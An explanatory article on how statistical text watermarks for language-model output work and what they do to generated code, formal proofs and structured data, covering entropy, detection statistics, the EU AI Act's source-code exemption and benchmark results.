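# Watermarking code, formal proofs and structured data

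## What is a text watermark, and why is marking code disputed?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a language model chooses. Readers do not notice it, but someone with a secret key can test a passage for the pattern and estimate how likely the model is to have written it. Where several words would work equally well, the key determines which one appears, so this kind of watermark adds no label or hidden characters. Ordinary prose has many such choices. Computer code, formal proofs (mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can check step by step) and structured data such as JSON (a format of named fields and values that programs exchange) have fewer, and one wrong symbol can make the whole output useless.

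Google has marked text from its Gemini products since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would mark text from its Claude models too, and users' most common complaint was that the mark would damage code. Whether they are right depends on how a model picks each word and at what step in that process the watermark's key is used.

### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols, and each token has a number in the model's fixed vocabulary. In an example from slides by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), the words "The capital of Germany is" enter the model as 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374, and the number 19846 comes out, which stands for "Berlin". Between input and output, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token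 distribution. A small program called a sampler draws one token at random from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

Sometimes several next tokens are plausible. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where either "grey" or "overcast" would fit. Suppose, with invented figures, that "grey" has a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "windy" 20%. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula multiplies each probability p by log₂(1/p) and adds the results, which here gives 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit. In Python, an opening bracket almost has to follow "for i in range". If the bracket has a probability of 99% and some other token the remaining 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, about a twelfth of a coin toss.

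Temperature changes the token probabilities before the software picks a token. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities in the weather example become 66%, 24% and 10%, and the entropy falls to 1.23 bits. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Programmers often run models at a low temperature to get the same dependable answer each time, which can reduce code's already low entropy before any watermark is applied.

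### Three ways to put a key into the choice

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) divides the published schemes into those whose key affects the next-token distribution and those whose key affects only the random numbers used to sample from it.

The green-list watermark changes the probabilities of the next token. At each step the software feeds the secret key and the preceding token or tokens into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number determines a shuffle of the vocabulary, which puts a set share of the tokens, often half, on a green list and the rest on a red list. The software then adds a constant, the bias strength, to the raw score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and samples as usual. The green list changes from step to step because the preceding token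 changes.

A bias strength of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If "overcast" is green in the weather example and the other two words are red, its probability rises from 30% to 76%, which no reader would mind. In the Python line, if the bracket is red and its unlikely alternative is green, the alternative's probability rises from 1% to about 7%. If that alternative is a wrong token, the program may no longer run. A smaller bias makes such errors rarer but also weakens the pattern.

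Gumbel-max sampling leaves the distribution alone. It comes from the line of work that Anthropic traces to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The key and the preceding tokens now produce one number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is that token's probability, and takes the token with the highest result. Say the key gives "grey" 0.40, "overcast" 0.70 and "windy" 0.55. The results are 0.40² = 0.16, then 0.70 to the power 3.33, which is 0.30, and finally 0.55⁵ = 0.05, so "overcast" wins although "grey" was likelier. (The name comes from an equivalent recipe that adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the maximum.)

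Over all possible keys, the rule selects a token with probability p exactly a share p of the time, so a reader of one response sees what ordinary sampling might have produced. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free. The watermark appears in the winning tokens' numbers, which tend to be high. A winning token with probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.77 for "overcast" and 0.503 for the bracket in the Python line. The average in unmarked text is 0.5, so the bracket provides almost no evidence of the watermark, and no setting of the scheme can change that without changing the distribution.

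Distortion-freeness applies only to a single response. In the basic form of Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the text so far determine every choice, so a programmer who asked for ten versions of a function would get the same one ten times. Nemecek and colleagues describe the general problem as a loss of diversity across responses. Implementers reduce it by varying the seed, the starting value for the random numbers. The loss of diversity matters more for code than for letters, because people generate several programs and keep the one that passes its tests.

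Both the Gemini mark and the Claude mark use SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The sampler first draws several candidates, possibly with repeats, from the unchanged next-token distribution. Suppose it draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a g-value for each token, in the simplest case 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, and ties are broken at random. If "grey" has 0 and the other two words have 1, "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "windy" beats the second. The next layer uses new g-values. If "overcast" now has 1 and "windy" has 0, "overcast" goes into the text. Adding layers biases the choice more strongly toward tokens with high g-values.

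In the Python line, all four candidates are brackets 96% of the time. Every match is then between identical tokens, so the bracket wins whatever its g-values are and provides no evidence of the watermark. A tournament can also do little harm to code, because only tokens drawn as candidates can win. The scheme is distortion-free with two candidates in each match. Using more than two strengthens the signal but distorts the distribution, which makes the scheme more like a green list.

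Watermarking code raises two separate concerns. A scheme that changes the model's output distribution can make the model more likely to choose a token that breaks the program. A distortion-free scheme does not make any single program worse on average, but where the model is nearly certain of the next token, the mark may be too weak to detect.

### Finding the mark, and measuring the damage

A detector is a program that takes a text and the key and computes a score. For a green list it rebuilds the list at every position and counts how many tokens were green. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, give or take, and the z-score measures the surplus in standard deviations:

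z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens is expected to contain 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 has a z-score of 4.2. For Gumbel-max sampling, the detector recomputes each token's r and adds up a quantity that grows steeply as r nears 1. For SynthID-Text, it can average the g-values.

The operator has to choose a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that score above it, and the true-positive rate is the share of marked texts that do. About 3 unmarked texts in 100,000 should score above a threshold of z = 4. *LLM Output Watermarking and AI Content Provenance*, an online engineering guide by alivedise, gives a true-positive rate of about 98.4% at that threshold for a green list with a bias strength of 2 and roughly 200 tokens.

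That figure applies to text in which the model had a choice of tokens. In a 200-token program, the syntax and the task might determine 150 tokens, and about 75 of those would be green by chance. Even if the watermark turned all of the other 50 green, the count would reach only 125 and the z-score 3.5, short of the threshold. Code also tends to repeat itself. A repeated line reproduces the same green lists and the same tokens, so a naive detector counts the same evidence many times. Careful detectors score each repeated stretch once, which further reduces the number of usable tokens.

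Published tests often condense all this into the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, a scheme can have a good AUROC and still catch few marked texts at the low false-positive rates that a real service would need. Those rates matter at scale because a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 10,000 of every million unmarked texts. Nemecek and colleagues recall that OpenAI cited this concern in 2024 when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built.

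Separate metrics measure how much a watermark damages the output. The most lenient is syntactic validity, which is whether the output parses in its language. It catches a missing bracket in a Python function but not a wrong return value. The stricter measure for code is pass@1, the share of programming problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. On a set of 164 problems, one extra failure lowers pass@1 by 0.6 percentage points, and a rerun with a different seed can easily flip several results, so small gaps between marked and unmarked code are weak evidence of damage without repeated runs. For structured data, the stricter measure is schema compliance, which is whether a document has the fields, types and values its schema requires. If the schema requires a whole number for "age", a record with "age": "forty" is valid JSON but fails.

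### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic disclosed its plan on its support pages in early August 2026 and expanded on it in the post of 14 August. Early coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), focused on press releases that people draft and Claude only cleans up. Online discussion turned mainly to code. Nemecek and colleagues report discussions with thousands of participants and users who cancelled subscriptions. They also report that a tool said to remove the mark collected more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

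Anthropic replied that the mark has no practical effect on quality. Part of its support comes from Google DeepMind, which served marked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly twenty million marked and unmarked responses. This is strong evidence about chat but little evidence about whether a program compiles, because few people run a test suite before rating an answer. Nemecek and colleagues tested marked code from two models whose weights anyone can download. They found that detection was near chance and that correctness fell by at most three points.

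According to Anthropic's post, "the watermark isn’t applied" where the task requires an exact output and a different term would make a statement false or break the program. Code therefore carries less of the watermark than most other text. The watermark can be applied where the choice is arbitrary, and Anthropic gives the example of comments, the notes to human readers that a computer skips when it runs the program. The company concludes that the effect on the working code is negligible "by definition".

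Most of this follows from the tournament, which a near-certain token wins anyway, so code needs no special switch. But the argument holds fully only in the distortion-free setting. Anthropic describes its method as changing only the source of the randomness, which fits that setting, but it has published neither the configuration nor any entropy threshold below which the mark turns off. High entropy also doesn't show that several answers would work. A model may assign substantial probability to two variable names when only one exists in the file. A distortion-free mark would not raise the chance of the wrong name, but Anthropic's description of the choices as harmless does not fit this case.

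According to Anthropic's support article *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as of early December 2026 the mark covers all text generated by the supported models, including several launched before August, whether through the programming interface (the API), the coding tool Claude Code or the chat app. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a user changes the temperature, or either of two settings that discard unlikely tokens, from its default. Anthropic does not mention source code in this article, and it does not mention tool calls (the structured requests through which a model operates other software) or structured output in either document. The phrase "all generated text" seems to include them, but the article also warns that some features may not support some kinds of mark. This matters in practice because Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documents a feature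 that holds Claude's replies to a developer's schema, and developers commonly do this with constrained decoding (blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema).

### What European law requires

Anthropic says it marks text because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable as such. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

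In its answers on *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, along with short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters and output that passes only between machines without any human exposure. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define source code broadly, as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The exemption can include comments that form an integral part of the code, and the Commission's examples include database queries, JSON configuration and schemas. An agent's web request, which no person is meant to read, is also exempt. The reasoning is that the duty exists to protect people from deception, and this material does not address people.

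The examples do not include formal proofs, though a proof written for a computer to check fits the definition well. It is less clear whether the definition covers a JSON reply whose fields hold paragraphs that an app will show to its users. The law firm William Fry, commenting before the Guidelines were final, read the exemption as covering comments inside the code but not separate documentation and explanations that the same system writes.

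A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies the law. The Commission published it in June 2026 and has since judged it an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and Anthropic is one of them. The first draft, which an Italian legal site reposted as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), listed feasible ways of marking software code among its open questions, along with very short texts, whose quality a mark would reduce. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts anything shorter as very short text. It also accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. The cut-off is close to the minimum length that alivedise gives for reliable green-list detection.

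Anthropic thus marks more than the Act requires, as users who object to marked code can fairly point out. It applies the watermark at the model level, whichever product the text comes from, and gives no reason for leaving it on inside code. One plausible reason is that a single response often mixes explanation with code, and the sampler would have to detect the boundary between them during generation. Outsiders cannot yet test on Claude itself whether the watermark harms users, because Anthropic offers no option to turn it off for comparison, and its detector remains in a private preview for regulators, researchers, the media and selected businesses.

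## How much entropy does a watermark need, and where does code have it?

A green-list watermark leaves evidence only at the steps where the bias changes which token the sampler picks. The rule for adding the bias determines the size of that effect, so simple arithmetic gives the number of tokens a detector needs and the amount of harm the bias does.

### What one token contributes

Let P be the total probability that the model gives to green tokens at some step, and d the bias strength. Adding d to a raw score multiplies that token's weight by e^d, so the green tokens together weigh P·e^d while the red ones keep 1 − P. Dividing the green weight by the total gives the chance that the sampler picks a green token:

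chance of green = P·e^d / (1 + (e^d − 1)·P)

With a bias strength of 2 and half the probability on green tokens, the chance of picking a green token rises from 50% to 88%. If green tokens hold all of the probability or none of it, the bias has no effect.

P varies from step to step because the colours do, so the relevant value for a long text is its average over colourings. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the model is choosing between two tokens. The pair then has four equally likely colourings. The table gives the chance of a green pick when the two tokens are equally likely and when their probabilities are 99% and 1%.

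| Colouring | 50/50 pair | 99/1 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both green | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first green | 88.1% | 99.9% |
| Only the second green | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| Both red | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Unmarked text is green 50% of the time. Watermarking raises that share by 19 percentage points for the even choice and by 1.7 for the near-certain token. For a text of n tokens whose average green share is g, the z-score averages 2√n × (g − 0.5), so the average reaches 4 at (2 / (g − 0.5))² tokens. That is about 110 tokens of even choices, or about 13,800 tokens at 99/1, which is well over a thousand lines of ordinary code. At those lengths, only about half of the marked texts would pass the threshold, because the z-scores scatter around their average. Catching nearly all of them takes more than twice the length.

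Biasing the near-certain token also does more harm relative to the evidence it gives. Averaged over all four colourings, the bias raises the unlikely token's chance from 1% to 2.3%. If a program has 50 such positions and the unlikely token would break it at any of them, the program comes out intact about 61% of the time without the mark and about 32% with it.

The bias can also do harm where the model is unsure. In a 70/30 choice where the 30% option is wrong, the bias raises the average chance of the wrong token from 30% to 35%, a larger absolute increase than for the 99/1 pair. But the green share is 67.6%, which gives the detector more than ten times as much surplus. The 70/30 choice therefore does less than half as much damage per point of green surplus, even on the pessimistic assumption that the 30% option is always wrong.

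*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the green list, starts with a rule that bars red tokens outright. Sixteen tokens are then enough for a z-score of 4. However, the sampler cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red, which is half the time. The same rule would forbid half of the brackets and colons in a program. The paper's softer rule only biases the sampler towards green tokens. The bias has little effect on near-certain tokens, so it mostly leaves them alone but also collects little evidence from them. The paper's example of text that is hard to mark is a line of C that sums an array in a loop. A human and a machine would write it the same way, and changing any of it would look odd or break the code.

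The paper also proves a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens. The bound uses a variant called spike entropy, which is the sum of p/(1 + zp) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability and z here is a constant set by the bias and the size of the green list. With a bias of 2 and half the vocabulary green, the expected green share is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy. A forced token has a spike entropy of 0.57, so the bound is exactly 50%. An even pair has 0.72, so the bound is 64%, a little under the true 69%.

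In their test on 200-token continuations of news articles, the average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the theorem gives a lower bound of 142 green tokens. The model produced 159.5 on average, or 80%. News prose thus gives more evidence per token than a coin toss does, and about 45 tokens of it bring the average z-score to 4. The 98.4% detection rate that alivedise's guide quotes comes from this experiment. The detector caught all 375 of the texts with the highest spike entropy, out of 500 in total. The texts it missed were mostly low-entropy ones in which the model was repeating memorised text.

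### How forced tokens dilute the signal

Real code mixes a few free tokens with many forced ones. Suppose a fraction f of a text's T tokens are free, each with the same green surplus s, and the model is certain of the rest. On average, half of the forced tokens are green by chance, so they add nothing to the expected surplus, which is f·T·s. They still add noise, because the detector counts all T tokens and the standard deviation is √T/2. The average z-score is therefore f times that of a fully free text of the same length.

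A detector that could skip the forced tokens would count only f·T tokens. The surplus would stay the same but the standard deviation would shrink to √(fT)/2, so the z-score would be √f times that of the fully free text. If a quarter of the tokens are even choices, the text needs about 1,800 tokens to average a z-score of 4 when the detector counts every token, and about 440 when it skips the forced ones.

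*Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) reports how many of a model's tokens exceeded an entropy of 0.9 on four benchmarks (sets of short programming problems with tests), along with the average length of the reference solutions. The last two columns below are calculations from those numbers. They use a bias of 2 and treat every token above 0.9 as an even two-way choice and all others as forced.

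| Benchmark | Average length (tokens) | Tokens above 0.9 | z-score, all tokens counted | z-score, forced tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 40 | 19.6% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 188 | 29.0% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 223 | 22.7% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 237 | 18.5% | 1.1 | 2.5 |

None of these averages reaches 4. The assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because tokens with an entropy above 0.9 usually have more than two options. At this bias, a free token can be green at most 88% of the time, and that rate would double every z-score in the table. HumanEval+ solutions would then average 5.6 with the forced tokens left out, but only 3.0 with all tokens counted. The short MBPP+ solutions would stay near 2 even with the forced tokens left out.

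Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* by modelling a 200-token text with low entropy. They used the theorem of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a bias of 2 and a lenient threshold of z = 2, which wrongly flags 2.28% of unmarked texts. A detector that counts every token would find about 107 green tokens, fewer than the 114 it needs, and would miss 84.1% of marked texts. Excluding the low-entropy tokens leaves only 24 to count but cuts the miss rate to 41.7%. Giving each token a weight that grows with its entropy lowers the miss rate further, to 33.4%. These rates are calculated from the theorem's minimum number of green tokens, so real detectors could do better.

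An ordinary green-list detector needs only the key and the text, but one that discards forced tokens must also run a language model over the text to find them. Its estimates of which tokens were forced are best when it has the original prompt, which an outsider with a piece of code rarely has.

### Limits for schemes that do not distort

Gumbel-max sampling avoids the harm, but it still needs entropy. Its detector recovers the random number r of each chosen token and usually adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text this score averages 1 per token, with a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, worked out how far the watermark raises the average. They wrote for a system that marks the actions of AI agents, but the sampling rule is the same one that Gumbel-max uses for tokens. If the choice is between N equally likely options, the average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N,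 so an even pair scores 1.5. For any distribution with entropy H, the average is at least:

1 + H/2

H is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A token that is certain to come next scores exactly 1, the same as unmarked text. The even pair has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the lower bound on its score is 1.35. The 99/1 pair has 0.056 nats, which gives a lower bound of 1.028, while the exact formula gives 1.048.

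These scores convert to text lengths the same way green shares do. An average z-score of 4 takes 64 tokens of 50/50 choices, or about 6,900 tokens of 99/1 choices. The Gumbel watermark therefore needs roughly half as much text as a green list with a bias of 2, and it doesn't change the chance of a wrong token. A stronger bias would let the green list match this length, but it would break more programs.

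Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, sets out how the necessary length depends on H, now the average entropy per token. The proof for the usual test requires a length proportional to 1/H². There is also a floor under every distortion-free scheme that chooses text one token at a time, even if the detector has access to the model. If δ is the error rate allowed in each direction, the text must have at least this many tokens:

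ln(1/(4δ)) / H

Halving the entropy therefore doubles the floor but quadruples the length the usual test requires. The table compares the three for the two example pairs, with δ set to 1 in 100,000 for the floor.

| | Green list, bias 2 | Gumbel-max, usual test | Floor for distortion-free schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 pairs | 110 | 64 | 15 |
| 99/1 pairs | 13,800 | 6,900 | 181 |

The columns use different standards, because the first two only bring the average z-score to 4 and the last requires that almost no text is missed. The floor is still far lower, which suggests that better detectors could exist. At the floor, the entropy of the whole text (the number of tokens times the entropy per token) is 10.1 nats, or 14.6 bits. However long a program is, it needs at least that much entropy, equivalent to about fifteen fair coin tosses, before any distortion-free scheme of this kind can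 mark it that reliably.

How close a detector can get to the floor depends on how the entropy is spread. Lattimore compares two kinds of text. In the first, every token has a small probability β of being the less likely of two options. In the second, a fraction β of the tokens are coin tosses and the rest are certain. A new test that gives extra weight to values of r very close to 1 needs roughly 1/β tokens of the first kind of text, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs about 1/β² tokens of the second kind, and a detector without access to the model can't do much better. Code is closer to the second kind. A classifier that picked out the forced tokens would reduce the length needed to roughly 1/β, matching the dilution result. The paper contains no full experiments. In brief trials, the new test did better than the usual one on artificial examples but slightly worse on real language.

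SynthID-Text's tournament has the same dependence on entropy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, show that in its two-candidate form the chance that the chosen token has a g-value of 1 in a given layer is:

3/4 − 1/4 × (the sum of the squared probabilities)

An even pair gives 62.5%, a 99/1 pair 50.5% and a certain token exactly 50%. The detector adds up the evidence from many layers (the paper uses 30), so weak evidence from a single layer is less of a problem than it seems. But each layer also leaves less choice for the next. After one layer, the even pair has become 75/25 in half of the cases, and the average for the next layer falls to 60.9%. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected entropy never rises from one layer to the next, so adding layers can't make up for the lack of entropy in a near-certain token.

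### Where a program has its entropy

To see where the free tokens are, suppose the prompt supplies the first line of a short function that should return the number of even values in a list.

```python
def count_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Counting each name, number, symbol and indented line break as one token, the body has 25 tokens. The model has a real choice at about four of them:

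| Token | Alternatives that also work |
|---|---|
| `total`, where it first appears | `count`, `result`, `evens`, `c` |
| `n`, after `for` | `num`, `x`, `number` |
| `n`, after `if` | `not`, continuing as `not n % 2` |
| `+=` | `=`, continuing as `= total + 1` |

Once the model has written `total` and `n`, every later use of those names has to match. The syntax or the task determines the zero, the keyword `in`, the colons and the indentation. This labelling is an illustration, and a particular model might be uncertain elsewhere, for example about whether to write a loop. But even if each of the four tokens were a choice between two equally likely options and the detector ignored the other 21, a green list with a bias of 2 would give an average z-score of only 0.76.

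Kim and colleagues measured this on benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight code model with 7 billion parameters. They sorted Python tokens into five kinds of syntax and a sixth group for everything else, such as names, numbers and the words in comments.

| Kind of token | Average entropy, MBPP+ | Average entropy, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (`if`, `return`, `for`) | 2.81 | 1.58 |
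| Everything else | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Types (`int`, `str`, `list`) | 1.83 | 1.09 |
| Delimiters (brackets, commas, colons) | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| Operators (`+`, `%`, `==`) | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Whitespace | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Keywords have the highest entropy on both benchmarks, and operators and whitespace the lowest. This makes sense because `return`, `if` and `for` at the start of a line begin different ways of solving the problem, whereas an opening bracket can be closed in only one way. Kim and colleagues take this as a warning that high entropy doesn't make a token safe to change, so their own scheme, STONE, leaves syntax tokens unmarked.

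On MBPP+, average entropy is at least 0.93 in every group, yet fewer than 20% of the tokens the model generated were above 0.9. If both measurements cover comparable text, a small number of very uncertain tokens must be raising the averages. On HumanEval+, syntax of any kind made up 12.6% of the tokens above the threshold, and keywords made up less than a tenth of that syntax. Most of the room for a watermark was in the remaining group.

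In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) also found that much of the evidence for a watermark is in variable names. When they renamed all the variables in watermarked programs, detection by their entropy-based scheme fell to an AUROC of about 0.8, because variable names make up a large share of the high-entropy tokens. Names are the part of a program that a person can most easily change without affecting what it does.

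A token's type is only a rough guide to its entropy. *EARL* (2025), a study of models that write hardware designs, computed the entropy at each position and found that the same keyword can be nearly certain in one place and uncertain in another. In one module, entropy was higher at `if` and `begin` and close to zero at `end`, `endmodule` and numbers. Similarly, the Python function above has an open choice at the first `total` and none at the last.

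Models also tend to make mistakes at uncertain tokens. According to *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026), errors and uncertainty in code models occur mostly at variable names and keywords. Prose tolerates a wrong word far better than code does, which *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls token fragility. The paper's method therefore estimates how likely a program is to be wrong from its few most uncertain tokens. Those tokens provide most of a watermark's signal, so a scheme that changes their probabilities affects some decisions that determine whether the program works.

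Lee and colleagues show an example from HumanEval, the benchmark that HumanEval+ extends with more tests. After `return`, the model's most likely next token was `sum`, which the reference solution also used. The green list happened to include `mean` but not `sum`, so the sampler picked `mean` and the program failed.

### Why low temperature shrinks the room

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of every choice except one between equally likely tokens. A 70/30 choice at temperature 1 has 0.88 bits of entropy. It becomes about 84/16 at 0.5, with 0.62 bits, and 98.6/1.4 at 0.2, with 0.11 bits. If the software adds a green-list bias of 2 after applying the temperature, a text made of such choices needs about 130 tokens to reach an average z-score of 4 at temperature 1, and about 7,200 at 0.2.

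If the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, a temperature of 0.2 also multiplies the bias by five, so a setting of 2 acts like 10. When only the 30% option is green, the sampler picks it 99.7% of the time. The watermark stays strong, but programmers chose the low temperature to make the model stick to its best answer, and it no longer does that.

A distortion-free scheme cannot get around the problem this way. Lee and colleagues used the code model StarCoder on HumanEval to test one called EXP-EDIT, which like Gumbel-max puts the key into the random draw. At the low temperature they used for code, its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. When they raised the temperature to 1 and let the sampler use the whole vocabulary, the AUROC rose to 0.733, but the unmarked model then solved only 18.3% of the problems on a single try, down from 33.4%. The extra randomness caused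 this drop. The watermark had no measurable effect on the pass rate, since marked code at the higher temperature passed 19.3%.

Results on two other Python benchmarks followed the same pattern. On ClassEval, where the model writes whole classes, raising the temperature only increased detection AUROC from 0.497 to 0.513. More randomness can create room for a watermark, but on these tests it also made many more programs fail.

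### Many correct programs, few free tokens

Most programming tasks have a very large number of correct solutions, but a watermark detector can use little of that variety. In the counting function, five names for the counter, four for the loop variable and two options at each of the other two choices give 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 working versions of the same loop. Yet 21 of the 25 tokens in any one version look forced, because each choice happens once and the text after it has to agree with it.

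The entropy of the whole program is the sum of the average entropies at each step, so the 80 versions add no entropy beyond that sum. If all 80 were equally likely, the program would have log₂ 80, or about 6.3, bits of entropy, an average of a quarter of a bit per token. The total is less than half of the 14.6 bits that Lattimore's floor requires at an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, give a lower limit on the miss rate that applies to whole outputs, so it covers schemes that choose between complete programs as well as those that mark single tokens. Suppose the false-positive rate must be at most α for any text a person might write. The lowest possible miss rate for a distortion-free scheme is then the sum of each output's probability minus α, taken over all outputs with probability above α.

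With 80 equally likely versions, each has a probability of 1.25%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each version exceeds that limit by 0.25 points, which adds up to 20% across all 80, so even a perfect scheme misses 20% of the marked copies. At the rate that corresponds to a z-score of 4, about 3 in 100,000, it misses 99.8%. To miss none at that rate, the model would need to spread its probability over more than 33,000 versions, each with a probability no higher than the limit. That is about the number of possible outcomes of fifteen coin tosses.

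Detection depends on how the model spreads its probability across versions of the code. If it writes one version 60% of the time, a perfect scheme at a false-positive rate of 1% misses at least 59% of marked copies, however many other correct versions exist. Low temperature concentrates probability on fewer versions. Longer code adds entropy, because each independent choice multiplies the number of possible versions. Ten functions with 80 equally likely versions each have about 63 bits between them, so a whole file can meet an entropy requirement that a single function can't. An ordinary detector would still have to deal with the forced tokens in that file.

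There are also many correct programs that the model would not normally write. The counting function could step through the list by index with a `while` loop, or build a second list of the even values and return its length. If the model almost never writes these versions, they add almost nothing to its entropy, and a distortion-free scheme can't favour them. A program that rewrites the finished code can use them, because its options come from the rules of the language rather than the model's probabilities.

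## What does a general-purpose watermark do to working code?

A general-purpose watermark applies the same rule to every token, whatever the model is writing. The damage it can do to a program depends on which token it changes.

### How one wrong token breaks a program

Take again the function that counts the even values in a list. Each row of the table changes one token in it.

| Right token | Wrong token | Result |
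|---|---|---|
| `in` | `of` | Python cannot parse the file |
| `==` | `=` | Python cannot parse the file |
| `total`, after `return` | `count` | The program crashes when it reaches this line |
| `==` | `!=` | The function counts odd numbers |
| `+=` | `=` | The function never returns more than 1 |
| Four spaces before `return` | Eight spaces | The function stops after the first number |

If a bracket is missing, Python cannot parse the file and nothing in it runs. The undefined name `count` doesn't stop the program from starting, because Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. A Java compiler would reject the name before the program started. The last three programs return wrong numbers without an error message, and a weak test can miss them. With `=` in place of `+=`, the function still gives the right answer for the list 1, 2, 3 because it contains only one even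 number.

A green-list bias raises the probability of a wrong operator just as it would that of a harmless synonym, because the bias depends only on whether the token is green. Suppose the model gives `==` a probability of 97% and `!=` 3%. If `!=` is green and `==` is red, a bias strength of 2 raises the probability of the wrong operator to 19%. This doesn't always break the program, because the model continues from whichever token the sampler picked. For example, it may write `n % 2 != 1` instead of `n % 2 == 0`, which is equivalent for integers. But later tokens can't fix a syntax error such as `for n of` in Python.

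Marked code must therefore both compile and produce the same output as before, according to *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), a paper on hiding marks in source code.

Warnings about watermarks often stress that code must remain syntactically valid. *PromptMark* (2026), which watermarks code by giving the model instructions, notes that small changes to tokens can break the syntax.

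Models that write code without a watermark mostly fail by producing code that runs but gives a wrong answer. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) found that of GPT-4o's 199 failed solutions, 183 gave a wrong answer, 10 crashed and 6 did not compile. A Claude model had 115 failures, including 80 wrong answers and 31 compile errors, which the study links to formatting that broke down in long step-by-step replies. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024), which classified 557 incorrect solutions by hand, gives a typical example of a wrong answer. A model asked to convert a number to binary called `str` instead of `bin`, so the function ran but returned the decimal digits.

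A watermark could cause more programs to fail to parse or to give wrong answers, and pass@1 counts both as failures. Nemecek and colleagues, who ran the most relevant test so far, report only pass@1 for code, so we can tell from their results how many more programs failed with the watermark, but not how many failed in each way.

### SynthID-Text on two open-weight models

Nemecek and colleagues could not turn off the watermark on Claude or Gemini, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the distortion-free configuration, which vendors report deploying. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 364 problems from the Python benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP.

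Each model answered every problem under three conditions: with the watermark, without it on the same random seed, and without it on a different seed. The last condition is the control, because a watermark has a measurable effect only if it changes the results more than a new seed does. Before the runs, the team decided to treat pass@1 scores within five percentage points of each other as equivalent.

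| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 with the mark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| pass@1 without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Difference, in points | +0.4 | −3.1 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −1.4 to +2.1 | excludes zero, extends just past −5 |
| Effect of a new seed alone | −0.6 (−1.3 to +0.1) | no comparable change |
| AUROC on code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| AUROC on prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |

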